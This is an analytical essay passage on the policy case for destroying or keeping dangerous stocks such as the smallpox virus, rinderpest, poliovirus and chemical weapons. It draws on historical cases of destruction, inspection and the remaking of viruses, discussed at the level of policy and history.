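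Damon and colleagues make the most detailed case that the work was unfinished. By 2014, regulators had not fully licensed the new drugs or widely approved tests that could tell smallpox from its relatives. Viruses related to smallpox had developed resistance to each of the two leading drugs in cell culture, and to one of them in a patient. The 2001 mousepox experiment had raised the possibility of a smallpox virus that could defeat vaccines. A laboratory with live variola could test new drugs, and combinations of drugs, before anyone needed them.

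Scientists also want to know why variola infects only humans, when most of its relatives move between species. Weinstein (2011) argues in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?* that variola and vaccinia can alter the human immune response in ways that scientists are only beginning to understand, and that studying these effects might require the intact virus.

This argument does not fit WHO's rules for the stocks. WHO strictly prohibits genetic engineering of variola, and Damon and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ideas about the virus's preference for humans hard to prove. Animals infected with variola also do not reproduce the human disease faithfully. Some progress is possible within the rules. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) introduces a CDC study, approved by WHO's advisory committee, that developed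 a way to study variola infection in mice. But the larger discoveries that Weinstein hopes for would probably require looser rules, and with them more risk, so they cannot be counted as benefits of keeping the stocks under the current rules.

Another argument against destruction is that it no longer achieves much, because laboratories could remake the virus. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* calls destruction "pointless" for this reason. But the same fact weakens the case for retention, because legitimate scientists could also remake the virus if they needed it. The two choices still differ, because a researcher or a thief could thaw a sample more quickly than build one.

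Many of the leading advocates of retention have worked with the virus or at the institutions that hold it. Damon headed CDC's poxvirus branch, Jahrling experimented with live variola, and Sandakhchiev directed VECTOR. They knew the subject better than almost anyone, but they also had research programs to lose. Henderson and Lane, who favored destruction, had spent years fighting the disease in the field and were attached to finishing that work.

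### Did retention pay off?

Since 2018, regulators have approved several new products against smallpox, and health agencies have used some of them against mpox. WHO says research on the stocks helped produce these benefits. The table separates what live variola contributed from what scientists learned by other means.

| Product | Approval | Role of live variola | Status for mpox |
|---|---|---|---|
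| Tecovirimat (drug) | United States, 2018, for smallpox | Confirmed activity in cells and infected monkeys; US approval relied on related viruses | Approved in the European Union and United Kingdom, 2022 |
| Brincidofovir (drug) | United States, 2021, for smallpox | Confirmed activity in cells; US approval relied on related viruses | Not approved as of early 2025 |
| NIOCH-14 (drug) | Russia, 2022 | VECTOR tested the drug against it | Approved in Russia, 2022 |
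| MVA-BN (vaccine) | United States, 2019 | Laboratories tested blood from vaccinated people against it | Approved in the United States, 2019; WHO prequalified it in 2024 |
| LC16m8 (vaccine) | Japan, 1975 | Same use as for MVA-BN | WHO emergency listing, 2024 |
| OrthopoxVac (vaccine) | Russia, 2022 | VECTOR tested blood from trial volunteers against it | Russia was working to manufacture it in early 2025 |

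Tecovirimat is the best test of the claim because it was the first drug approved for smallpox. Researchers discovered it using vaccinia and other relatives of variola. They could not ethically infect people with smallpox to test the drug, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted evidence from animals and safety trials in healthy volunteers. Jahrling and others had hoped that monkeys infected with variola would provide the animal evidence, but their disease differed too much from human smallpox, so the FDA relied on monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox.

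Live variola therefore helped confirm that tecovirimat worked. Damon and colleagues report limited studies in which the drug protected monkeys from dying of variola and reduced the amount of virus they shed. These studies were useful because a drug that stops vaccinia could conceivably fail against variola. But scientists would still have found tecovirimat without the stocks, and the FDA could still have approved it on the evidence it used.

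Live variola mattered even less for vaccines. MVA-BN and LC16m8 descend from weakened vaccinia strains developed decades ago. WHO describes a successful trial that compared a newer vaccine with an established one, a comparison that requires no variola. Researchers did use the live virus to check whether antibodies from vaccinated people could neutralize it. WHO slides on the 2020–2023 research program list such checks for MVA-BN, LC16m8 and the Russian vaccine.

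In 2018 most members of WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research saw no need to keep live virus for vaccine development beyond studies already approved. They were divided over whether it was needed for diagnostic tests. Most thought it was needed to develop more drugs, particularly a second one that worked differently from tecovirimat.

Brincidofovir, which blocks the virus from copying its DNA, met that description when the FDA approved it in 2021. NIOCH-14 does not, because the body converts it to tecovirimat, and a virus that resists one will probably resist the other. Brincidofovir's approval met the committee's main remaining goal three years after the committee named it, but the Assembly still did not set a date. The committee has since found further reasons for the research. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) notes early evidence of resistance to tecovirimat in rare patients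 who needed long treatment for mpox, and the committee wants more drugs. Resistance is a real problem, but defenses can always be improved, so a research program that ends only when they are good enough needs someone to define "good enough".

Advocates now base much of their case on mpox. From January 2022 to July 2026, 145 countries and territories reported 190,683 confirmed cases and 529 deaths, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). In studies of the 2022 US outbreak, two doses of MVA-BN prevented roughly two-thirds of cases or more. But tecovirimat did not heal patients' sores faster than a placebo in two trials that reported in 2024, one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the other mainly in the Americas.

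The National Academies committee, which included Damon, concluded that most mpox treatments exist because governments invested in smallpox treatments. It did not credit the stocks themselves, and its instructions excluded the question of whether to destroy or keep them. The committee also concluded that investing directly in drugs against the related viruses now circulating could help prepare for smallpox too, and would probably be useful sooner. Smallpox money clearly helped in the mpox outbreaks, but governments spent it because they feared an attack or an undeclared stock, and they would have had the same fear if Atlanta and Koltsovo had destroyed their stocks in 1999.

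Keeping the stocks has given scientists more confidence that drugs and vaccines developed with safer viruses would work against smallpox. That benefit is smaller than advocates of retention usually suggest, and its value depends on how likely smallpox is to return, which nobody can estimate well.

### Forgotten vials

In mid-2014 an FDA researcher clearing out a storage area on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland found a box of old vials. WHO counts sixteen that were labelled as variola or that investigators suspected of containing it. Six did, and the virus in all six could still infect cells. The vials dated from around the 1950s, and nobody had been guarding them. Grens reports in *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* that a later review found weaknesses in security but judged the response to the discovery appropriate.

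CDC sequenced the virus in the six vials and identified three known strains and one that scientists had not seen before. Officials then destroyed the vials in 2015, in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. They evidently thought a complete sequence was an adequate record even of a new strain. Supporters of destruction can fairly ask why it would not be adequate for the rest of the collection. Part of the answer is that losing six vials did little harm to research because hundreds of other samples remained to test drugs against, which would not be true of losing the last vial.

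South Africa's case was more orderly. It destroyed its live virus in the 1980s but kept cloned fragments of variola DNA for about thirty more years, until it destroyed those before witnesses from WHO in January 2014. Fragments cannot infect anyone, so the immediate danger was much smaller than in Maryland. WHO still controls such fragments, and allows no laboratory outside the two repositories to hold more than 20 percent of the genome.

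In November 2021, a worker cleaning a freezer at a Merck laboratory near Philadelphia found vials labeled "smallpox". CDC tested them and found vaccinia, the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. A vial of variola could just as easily carry a harmless label, or none, so an inventory that relies on labels cannot prove that a building is free of variola.

Supporters of retention take the Maryland vials as evidence that destroying the official stocks would not rid the world of smallpox virus. They are right, and a government that destroyed its stock would still need vaccine, tests and drugs. But keeping the official stocks did not prevent or reveal the forgotten ones, and searching old freezers reduces the danger from forgotten vials whether or not the laboratories in Atlanta and Koltsovo keep their samples. The finds also show supporters of destruction how hard it would be to verify that no virus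 remains, since the US government lost track of live smallpox virus on one of its best-known research campuses for some sixty years.

### Oversight after the US withdrawal from WHO

By 2024 WHO's advisory committee was no longer divided. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page says the committee advised by consensus that the virus be kept for research on smallpox and mpox, and that the Assembly endorsed this in 2024. WHO's 2025 progress report is a little more cautious, recording that member states noted the benefits of the research and said it should continue. Either way, the Assembly had moved from granting extensions to planning for the stocks to be kept, with its next review due in 2029, or sooner if needed.

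A 2007 World Health Assembly resolution requires WHO to inspect both smallpox repositories every two years. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* page, independent experts usually visit when a laboratory has shut down for annual maintenance, so that they can enter areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling live virus. WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive details.

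WHO has not always kept to the schedule. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show a gap of three years at CDC, between 2019 and 2022, and one of more than four and a half years at VECTOR, between early 2019 and October 2023. Both gaps overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. The gap at VECTOR was particularly unfortunate because an explosion there in September 2019 injured one person and started a fire, and WHO's inspectors did not return for another four years. Russian authorities said that the room where it happened, which was under repair, held no biological material (Firstpost, 2019). WHO most recently inspected VECTOR on November 3–8, 2025.

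The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on January 22, 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). The US Department of Health and Human Services said it would now deal with WHO only as needed to carry out the withdrawal. WHO's team still inspected the CDC repository in Atlanta from April 27 to May 1, 2026, as scheduled before the withdrawal, although the department's statement, taken literally, would have ended inspections there. WHO (2026) reports that the laboratory continued to meet international standards and needed no immediate corrections. The inspectors identified areas for improvement and asked CDC for a plan of action.

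WHO's summary cites the 2007 resolution as the mandate for the visit, but the United States no longer belongs to the Assembly that passed it. The inspection seems to have depended on American consent, which a later official could withdraw without breaking any membership obligation. It is also unclear whether CDC will keep asking WHO's committee to approve its experiments. David Evans, a Canadian virologist who has twice inspected the CDC laboratories, says in the article that Talk With Rattan reposted that withdrawal may not make a leak more likely. He thinks the arrangement is valuable mainly because it keeps people talking and reduces suspicion of illicit work. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, says the United States also needs WHO if it wants anyone to inspect the Russian laboratory.

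Neither inspection can resolve the American suspicion about Russia, because the teams examine only the declared repository, not anything a government might keep elsewhere. Safe custody also requires expert staff as well as good locks. CDC has lost many members of its poxvirus team to layoffs, hiring freezes and resignations, according to *New York Times* reporting that the campaign group Protect Our Care quotes. A repository with few experts gains less from its samples and has fewer people who would notice a mistake.

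If WHO keeps to a two-year schedule, it will return to VECTOR in late 2027 and to CDC in spring 2028. When the Assembly considers the stocks again in 2029, Russia will have a vote if it is still a member, but the United States won't unless it rejoins.

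## What did past destructions achieve, and when did they backfire?

Governments have put off a decision on smallpox, but the holders of many other dangerous collections have destroyed theirs. International programs to get rid of a cattle virus, poliovirus and chemical weapons have largely achieved their founders' aims. Other attempts went wrong. The CIA kept a poison that President Nixon had told the government to destroy, a university may have destroyed evidence, Iraq lost the means to prove it had disarmed, and a hospital threw away research samples that scientists were about to move to another laboratory.

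### Rinderpest: keep the sequence, destroy the virus

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, could kill every animal in a susceptible herd. In 2011 the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) declared it eradicated. It was the second disease to be eradicated, after smallpox. *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 44 laboratories in 35 countries said in 2011 that they still kept material containing the virus.

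Most of these samples contributed very little to science. When Budke and colleagues searched 21 databases for rinderpest research published since 2011, they found only 17 studies that merited a full reading. The disease could also return from any freezer that held the samples. But the samples preserved a record of decades of the virus's evolution, which some scientists objected to losing.

FAO and WOAH answered the objection with a policy called "sequence and destroy", which began in 2015. A laboratory reads the whole genome of each virus it holds, puts the sequence in a public database, and then destroys the sample. The Pirbright Institute in England, which had the oldest and largest archive, went first. Its *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019) reports that the institute destroyed the last of the archive on June 14, 2019, bringing the total to more than 2,500 samples,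 some from the 1950s. Its later account, *Rinderpest destruction*, gives nearly 200 sequenced samples and more than 3,000 destroyed vials, many of which were presumably duplicates. Pirbright also agreed to share its list of sequenced strains so that other laboratories could destroy their copies without sequencing them again.

The word "final" in Pirbright's announcement was a slight exaggeration, because the institute kept a few reference samples. It is still an approved holder of the virus, and British counterterrorism officials inspect its security (Baron, 2025, *WOAH Reference Laboratory Reports Activities 2025*).

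Scientists lose much less by destroying virus samples if they sequence them first. If rinderpest reappeared, investigators could compare the new virus with the public sequences to trace its origin. WOAH adds that scientists could rebuild the live virus from its sequence if needed. Other people could do the same, so the policy replaces some of the physical danger with an information hazard. That is probably a good trade for a virus that infects cattle and not people, because it reduces the risk of accidental release, and anyone rebuilding the virus would have to do so deliberately.

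The two organizations kept some rinderpest vaccine rather than trying to destroy everything. Scientists had hoped that the vaccine against a related disease of sheep and goats would also protect cattle against rinderpest, but research done after eradication showed that it did not. Budke and colleagues say this led to a decision to maintain and even expand the emergency vaccine stocks. If laboratories had destroyed the vaccine strains in 2011 along with everything else, that finding would have come too late.

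The number of institutes known to hold rinderpest material had fallen to 14, in 12 countries, by 2021 and to 12 by 2025. FAO and WOAH had inspected and approved eight of those 12. WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), a draft resolution for its annual assembly, again lists eight approved facilities. Under the draft, only vaccine strains, finished vaccine and the materials for making it count as essential, and the facilities should destroy the rest, including strains collected from sick animals.

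Some holders have not joined the effort, and some stocks may be undiscovered. In 2021, two of the six unapproved institutes had no plans to destroy their stocks or hand them over. Several directors told Budke and colleagues that they were not familiar with what was in their own collections. At one approved facility, a sample of the sheep and goat virus also contained rinderpest, probably because staff had handled both viruses in the same period in the late 1990s. The facility destroyed every contaminated sample and found no sign that it had sent any elsewhere. Laboratories that never listed any rinderpest could also have contaminated samples without knowing it.

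### Polio: make the holder justify keeping it

Poliovirus is harder to give up because it is still spreading. Experts have declared two of its three wild types eradicated, but type 1 persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In November 2025, the commission that certifies eradication concluded that it could not certify the end of type 1 before 2029, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026). Some laboratories need the virus to make vaccines, check diagnostic tests and study antiviral drugs. Most others have it left over from old research, or in stored stool and sewage samples not collected for polio research.

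Countries therefore survey their laboratories, and each one that holds poliovirus can destroy it, inactivate it, transfer it to another laboratory, or apply for certification to keep it. To be certified, a facility must meet a standard with 158 clauses, covering matters from risk assessment to protective clothing (Ottendorfer, Vander Kelen and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities*). It also needs a well-vaccinated population around it and a sewage system that would remove most of any virus that got out.

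A laboratory that had kept poliovirus out of habit now had to pay for all of this or give the virus up. The smallpox stocks stay in the freezer if nobody acts, but the polio program puts the burden on the holder, and most holders have decided that keeping the virus isn't worth it. Britain had ten potential poliovirus facilities in 2016 and one by 2025, according to the government page *UK National Authority for Containment (UK NAC)*. *Towards an effective poliovirus laboratory containment strategy in Nigeria* reports that laboratories there destroyed all the infectious polio material identified in a 2015 survey of 20,638 biomedical facilities.

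In the United States, 100 facilities reported material that fell under the rules between 2017 and 2024. Ottendorfer and colleagues, who work for or with the national authority that runs the program, give these figures:

| Material | Facilities holding it at first | Facilities holding it by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, wild or vaccine-derived | 63 | 31 |
| Type 2, wild or vaccine-derived | 35 | 8 |
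| Type 2, oral vaccine strain | 36 | 11 |
| Type 3, wild or vaccine-derived | 40 | 8 |
| Untyped | 13 | 1 |

Some facilities held more than one type. The fall is smallest for type 1, the only type whose wild form still circulates and the last one the program turned to.

Reducing the number of laboratories lowers the risk of a leak even if the remaining ones are no safer than before. At an illustrative risk of 0.2 percent per site each year, ten sites would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one leak in fifty years, compared with 9.5 percent for one site.

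The survey is reliable only if the vials are labeled correctly. When the US authority checked its data, it found that five of 14 facilities had listed wild type 1 strains as vaccine strains, which face looser rules. The authority also lost contact with one facility after endorsing it for the first stage of certification.

Certifying the laboratories that keep the virus has been much slower than getting the others to destroy it. On August 3, 2026, there were 70 designated facilities in 20 countries, and only ten had full certification, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026). The United States had 22 of the 70, more than any other country, but none of its facilities was fully certified. The deadline for all of them is the end of 2026, and most will surely miss it. After the United States decided to leave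 WHO, the American authority began work on its own certification scheme. *Navigating change* (Ottendorfer, Haynes Smith and Jorgensen, 2026) says the scheme will draw on international laboratory standards and use a national committee. That could work just as well, but other countries will have less reason to trust a certificate that the United States awards to its own facilities.

### Chemical weapons: destroy what was declared

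The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, requires its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The United States was the last country with a declared stockpile, and on July 7, 2023, OPCW (2023) confirmed that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed. Its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tons. Almost all of it belonged to Russia, which had declared roughly 40,000 tons, and the United States, which had declared nearly 30,000.

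Under the Convention, neither government had to go first and hope that the other would follow, as it would have with unilateral destruction, because both had accepted the same obligation and the same inspectors. The inspectors could also compare what went into the destruction plants with what the government had declared years earlier, which isn't possible with a single staged burning.

Inspectors could not so easily check whether the declarations were complete. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* lists Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as countries still outside the treaty. It also notes that the OPCW and many governments have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks and using them. Inspected destruction removed an enormous quantity of poison and the danger that it would leak on people living nearby. It did not end chemical warfare or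 erase the knowledge of how to make these weapons.

The treaty still lets a country hold up to one metric ton in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks and detectors. One ton of nerve agent is a lot if someone steals it, but it is a tiny fraction of the old arsenals. A country that gave up even this much would have to trust protective equipment that nobody had tested against the real chemicals. Vaccine plants keep some poliovirus because of the same worry, which is also the main argument for keeping smallpox.

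### The toxin that the CIA kept

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins on February 14, 1970. The US Army then destroyed its stocks. The CIA had its own small supply of poisons at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research center in Maryland, and some of it survived.

In May 1975, the CIA found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a storeroom in Washington. *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history, describes the toxin as enough to kill thousands of people. According to an internal CIA account, the agency went looking for it because officials reviewing old project files could not tell what had happened to the Fort Detrick stockpile. People who knew the project had the impression that the stockpile had been destroyed, but nobody could find a record that confirmed this. A Senate committee under Frank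 Church held public hearings on the matter that September, published as *Intelligence Activities* (1975).

Nathan Gordon, the CIA chemist in charge of the toxin in 1970, testified that he had never received an order to destroy it. Time's *Intelligence*, an article from the week of the hearings, says the order should have reached Gordon from the agency's director through the head of technical services. It also reports another explanation, that officials could not bear to see the toxin destroyed because each gram took so much shellfish to make. The senators heard evidence that middle-level officials had deliberately ignored the president but, whatever the reason, nobody above them asked for proof that the toxin had been destroyed.

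The records were also incomplete. A Defense Department witness told the Church Committee that the first inventory of toxins seemed to date from February 17, 1970, three days after Nixon's order, and that no inventory listed about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon remembered accepting a CIA stockpile of 5 grams, less than half of what the agency later found. Comparing the Army's destruction records with its inventory would not have revealed that any toxin was missing, because the inventory didn't include it.

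None of the toxin leaked, but keeping it damaged trust in the agency and in the government's claim that it had given up such weapons. This happened because Nixon's order required no inventory beforehand and no signed record afterward. The toxin later went to scientists, who use it to study how nerves carry signals and would have lost a scarce supply if Gordon had followed the order. That doesn't vindicate the officials who kept it. According to Time, the same storeroom held other poisons that the agency considered exempt from the order, so the officials could evidently have asked for an exemption. Outside scientists also couldn't use the toxin while it was secret.

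### Iowa State's anthrax cultures

The first victim of the 2001 anthrax letters fell ill in Florida, and doctors reported the case on October 4. Within a week, unnamed sources close to the FBI suggested that the bacteria might have come from a laboratory in Iowa, according to Democracy Now!'s *FBI announces launch of criminal investigation* (2001). Iowa's governor ordered state troopers, the National Guard and local police to protect the places in the state that held anthrax, including Iowa State University, whose veterinary college had a collection of old cultures.

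Norman Cheville, the college's dean, later explained the university's decision to the student newspaper, the Iowa State Daily (*Ames anthrax famous, but strain from other state*). He said the university asked the FBI whether the cultures mattered to the investigation, and the FBI said no. No other repository wanted them, because the national one already had the genetic material. The cultures had some value for teaching, but round-the-clock guards would have cost $30,000 a month, which Cheville preferred to spend on students. At 5:30 that evening, staff bagged the whole collection and sterilized it with steam.

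The decision to destroy the cultures weighed costs and benefits fairly sensibly, and more carefully than most accounts suggest. If it was a mistake, it was because the FBI could not have known the answer to the university's first question. Investigators had only just identified the attack bacteria as the Ames strain, and they would need years to work out how to tell one laboratory's Ames from another's. A culture that looked irrelevant in October 2001 might have been useful for comparison later.

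There is little evidence that the destruction hampered the investigation, although doc.surf's encyclopedia article *2001 anthrax attacks* states it as fact. *The Ames strain* (O'Rourke, 2001) reports that Iowa State did not have the Ames strain at the time, and that the strain got its name from a culture that a federal veterinary laboratory in the city of Ames had sent elsewhere. So the university probably did not destroy the source of the attacks or any close relative of it. But the collection could have included a mislabeled culture, and no test could rule that out after staff had sterilized everything.

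The FBI made a similar mistake with material that clearly did matter. In February 2002 Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher who later became the main suspect, gave investigators a sample from his laboratory. The New York Sun's *FBI Destroyed Unique Anthrax Strain* reports that the bureau destroyed it because Ivins had not prepared it as a court order required. Years later the FBI needed that sample, and it could still test a duplicate because the geneticist Paul Keim had kept one. *Paul Keim* (Moughty, 2011) describes his laboratory in Arizona as the repository for the investigation's samples.

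In both cases the harm came from the timing. Iowa State could have destroyed its cultures a year earlier, or after the case closed, and nobody would have complained. During an open investigation, $30,000 a month was a modest price for keeping them, and the federal government had a much better reason than the university to pay it.

### Iraq's secret destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq was to disclose what it had, inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would verify the disclosure, and Iraq would then destroy everything under international supervision.

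Iraq at first disclosed only part of its arsenal. In March 1992 it admitted this, but said that it had secretly destroyed the undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq had failed to declare two-thirds of its working missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. Iraq was in effect asking UNSCOM to believe that it had no weapons left, even though it had already lied about them.

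UNSCOM tried to check with a material balance. If a country made or imported $M$ munitions, used $U$ and destroyed $D$, the number that remain is

$$R = M - U - D.$$

Suppose a government made 10,000 shells, fired 6,000 and says it blew up the other 4,000. If inspectors watch the explosions, no shells are unaccounted for and $R$ is zero. If they arrive later and can confirm only 3,450 from the fragments, 550 shells are unaccounted for, whether those are in pieces under the sand or intact in a bunker. Similarly, UNSCOM could not account for about 550 munitions filled with mustard gas and some 16,000 empty ones, mainly because Iraq had destroyed so much without witnesses.

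The other terms were uncertain too. *Biological programme reported hidden*, an account of a briefing by UNSCOM chairman Rolf Ekeus, notes that Iraq had given false figures for how many missiles it had. If inspectors don't know how many missiles a country started with, they can't show that none are left, however many fragments they dig up.

In a 1999 report to the Security Council, United Nations inspectors listed Iraq's "extensive, unilateral and secret destruction" of weapons among the main things that had damaged their work. Four years later, their successors at UNMOVIC still had unanswered questions, and their report *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (March 6, 2003) ran to 173 pages. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq two weeks later, partly on the grounds that it was hiding weapons. Their search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical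 weapons in 1991, much as it had said.

Missing paperwork was only part of the reason for the war. The invading governments had other motives, and Iraq had given inspectors many other reasons for distrust, including a biological weapons program that it hid for years. The Project on Defense Alternatives also suggests that the inspectors' methods may have been unable to resolve some of the remaining doubts. Still, getting rid of the weapons was what the Security Council had asked for, and it made the region safer. Iraq got almost no credit for it because it had acted alone and in secret, so it lost all the military value of the weapons while other governments treated it as if it were still armed.

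### The Pittsburgh Legionella collection

*Legionella* is the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people usually catch from contaminated water systems. Victor Yu and Janet Stout had studied it since the 1970s at a veterans' hospital in Pittsburgh. Stout (2008) told Congress that their collection held more than 8,000 specimens from 1979 to 2006. It also included other bacteria and thousands of samples of patients' blood serum, urine and respiratory fluid.

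The hospital closed their laboratory in 2006. On December 4 of that year, it destroyed the collection while its transfer to the University of Pittsburgh was already under way, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Biobanking* (2008). Late that afternoon, according to committee staff findings described in *Opening Statement By Chairman Brad Miller*, the associate chief of staff for clinical services told two employees from another laboratory to destroy the specimens. She said the hospital's director had ordered her to do so.

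Fierce Healthcare's *VA Pittsburgh under fire after destroying samples* quotes the hospital's statement that it had destroyed only specimens without clear labels, about 4,000 of them, to protect patients and staff. Stout testified that she had entered the specimens in a logbook and a computer file so that other people could find them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, even allowing for a few badly labeled vials. In any case, the hospital could easily have resolved any doubts about the labels by asking the two scientists who had written them.

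The collection posed little danger. *Legionella* is common in water and rarely if ever passes between people, and the collection was about to leave the building anyway. It also had considerable value, because old specimens let scientists trace how a bacterium has changed or test a new diagnostic method on samples from patients whose illness they already understand. Snydman (2008), an infectious disease specialist who had protested to the hospital, told Congress that Yu and Stout's work was of the highest caliber in the world.

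Yu later went much further in a written statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2013), where he linked the laboratory's closure to at least five deaths in a later outbreak of Legionnaires' disease at the same hospital. He thought the patients had most likely died because they received the right antibiotics too late or not at all. Yu had lost his laboratory, so he was not a neutral witness. His argument is also about the loss of experienced staff, who would have monitored the water supply and recognized the disease. It is a poor argument against destroying frozen specimens, which could not have done either.

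Iowa State's decision would have been harmless at another time, and Iraq's would have reassured the world if inspectors had been there. In Pittsburgh, the destruction itself caused the loss, so different timing or more witnesses would not have helped. The hospital could have reduced the loss by letting the scientists sort the collection first. Sequencing works well for rinderpest, but it would have saved only part of the Pittsburgh collection, because a genome can replace a bacterium for many uses but cannot replace serum from a patient who recovered in 1985.

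### South Africa's bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It dismantled them before it accepted international inspection of its nuclear material in 1991, and the inventory it submitted that year did not list them. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the program to Parliament on March 24, 1993. By then the government had also destroyed records. *South Africa* (2023), a notice from the time posted by an archive, reports the government's claim that it had destroyed every component of the program, including drawings and computer software.

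Like Iraq, South Africa had armed and disarmed in secret, given inspectors an incomplete declaration and then asked them to believe that nothing was left. Yet by August 19, 1994, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had verified that the country had dismantled six finished weapons and a partly finished seventh, according to South African History Online.

The inspectors managed this with the records that South Africa had not destroyed. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), written by three people who took part in the work, explains that it relied on accounting and operating records from the years when the plants were running, and on access to facilities that had since closed. A bomb of this kind needs highly enriched uranium, which comes only from large plants that use measurable amounts of raw material and electricity. From these records,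 inspectors could estimate how much uranium the country had ever enriched and compare the total with what it now declared. If the two agreed, no enriched uranium was left over for an eighth bomb.

One inspector recalled, in a training transcript from PNNL, a US government laboratory, that South Africa had kept important parts from each bomb and numbered records of what had gone into it. That doesn't fit well with the claim that the government had destroyed every component. Perhaps it had destroyed the parts that revealed the design and kept some of the electronics. The inspector thought it was good that South Africa had kept the parts it did.

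Destroying the drawings was defensible, because a working bomb design is a clear data hazard and inspectors didn't need the drawings to count the bombs. But the government also mistakenly destroyed some of the program's history, which slowed the accounting and left the IAEA to reconstruct events from thousands of pages of other documents. It could have burned the designs and kept the records of quantities, dates and serial numbers, which would have helped inspectors a great deal and been almost useless for making a bomb.

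South Africa also behaved differently from Iraq after it confessed. It opened its sites and archives, and it had no obvious reason to cheat, since it had chosen to disarm without being forced to. But cooperation alone would not have been enough. Enriched uranium does not multiply, so an inspector who knows how much a country made can set a firm limit on how much it could be hiding. Even perfect production records would set no such limit for viruses, which multiply, or for files, which can be copied without a trace.

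## Can what was destroyed be made again?

Even if inspectors could account for every vial and file, someone might make the artifact again. How much this matters depends on who could do it. As in the smallpox debate, if an artifact is easy to remake, we lose less by destroying it but also gain less protection.

Suppose a hostile group has a probability $s$ of stealing the artifact from its holder and, independently, a probability $r$ of making it from scratch. While the stock exists, the group's chance of getting the artifact is $1-(1-s)(1-r)$. Once the stock is gone, the chance is $r$. Destruction therefore lowers it by

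$$s(1-r).$$

If $s$ is 2 percent (an invented figure), destruction lowers the group's chance by 2 percentage points when remaking is impossible, by 1 point when $r$ is 50 percent, and by 0.2 points when $r$ is 90 percent. Destroying a vial also removes the risk that it will accidentally infect a laboratory worker, however easily someone else could make another.

The best candidate for destruction is something that its holder could remake but an enemy could not. Under current rules, smallpox is closer to the opposite case. WHO prohibits any attempt to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and since July 2026 US policy has barred federal funding for remaking extinct agents. Law-abiding scientists could not replace the stocks unless those rules changed, but a terrorist would ignore them.

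### Two viruses that came back

The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 killed an estimated 50 million people. No laboratory kept the virus, because nobody isolated a human influenza virus until the 1930s. In October 2005 researchers published the full genetic sequence of the 1918 virus and reported reconstructing the virus and testing it in mice.

NSABB reviewed the papers beforehand and unanimously supported publication. In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005), Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, and Julie Gerberding, then head of CDC, gave the official reasons. They wrote that the techniques were already accessible to anyone with the will and means to use them, that a worldwide ban on such research would be impossible to enforce, and that the findings would help scientists watch for dangerous changes in H5N1 bird flu. But last-minute concerns from federal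 agencies and the health secretary nearly stopped publication, according to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known*.

Fauci and Gerberding called the benefits "certain" and the risks "theoretical", but this contrast was too simple. They wrote only that the work "may lead" to new targets for drugs and vaccines. The reconstruction also created a new risk, because the virus could now escape from a laboratory.

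They did not mention smallpox, but the case bears on both sides of that dispute. Scientists had brought back a virus after more than eighty years without a stock anywhere, so destroying the smallpox stocks could not guarantee that smallpox was gone for good. Their success also made destruction look less harmful to research, because they had recovered a lost virus that they wanted to study.

By 2014 advocates of keeping the smallpox stocks, including Damon and her co-authors, were arguing that synthetic biology made final destruction "problematic", as quoted in Grant's news report *Researchers*. The following year a scientific working group reached a similar conclusion for WHO. WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) reports that it will always be possible to recreate variola, and that destroying the stocks is therefore "not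 irrevocable".

The synthesis of horsepox came close to demonstrating this prediction. A Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans assembled the virus, a relative of variola that does not infect people, and published the work in January 2018. Koblentz (2017), in *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*, had already called the experiment the crossing of a Rubicon. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, thought it only demonstrated an ability that scientists already assumed existed and that would remain whatever controls governments adopted.

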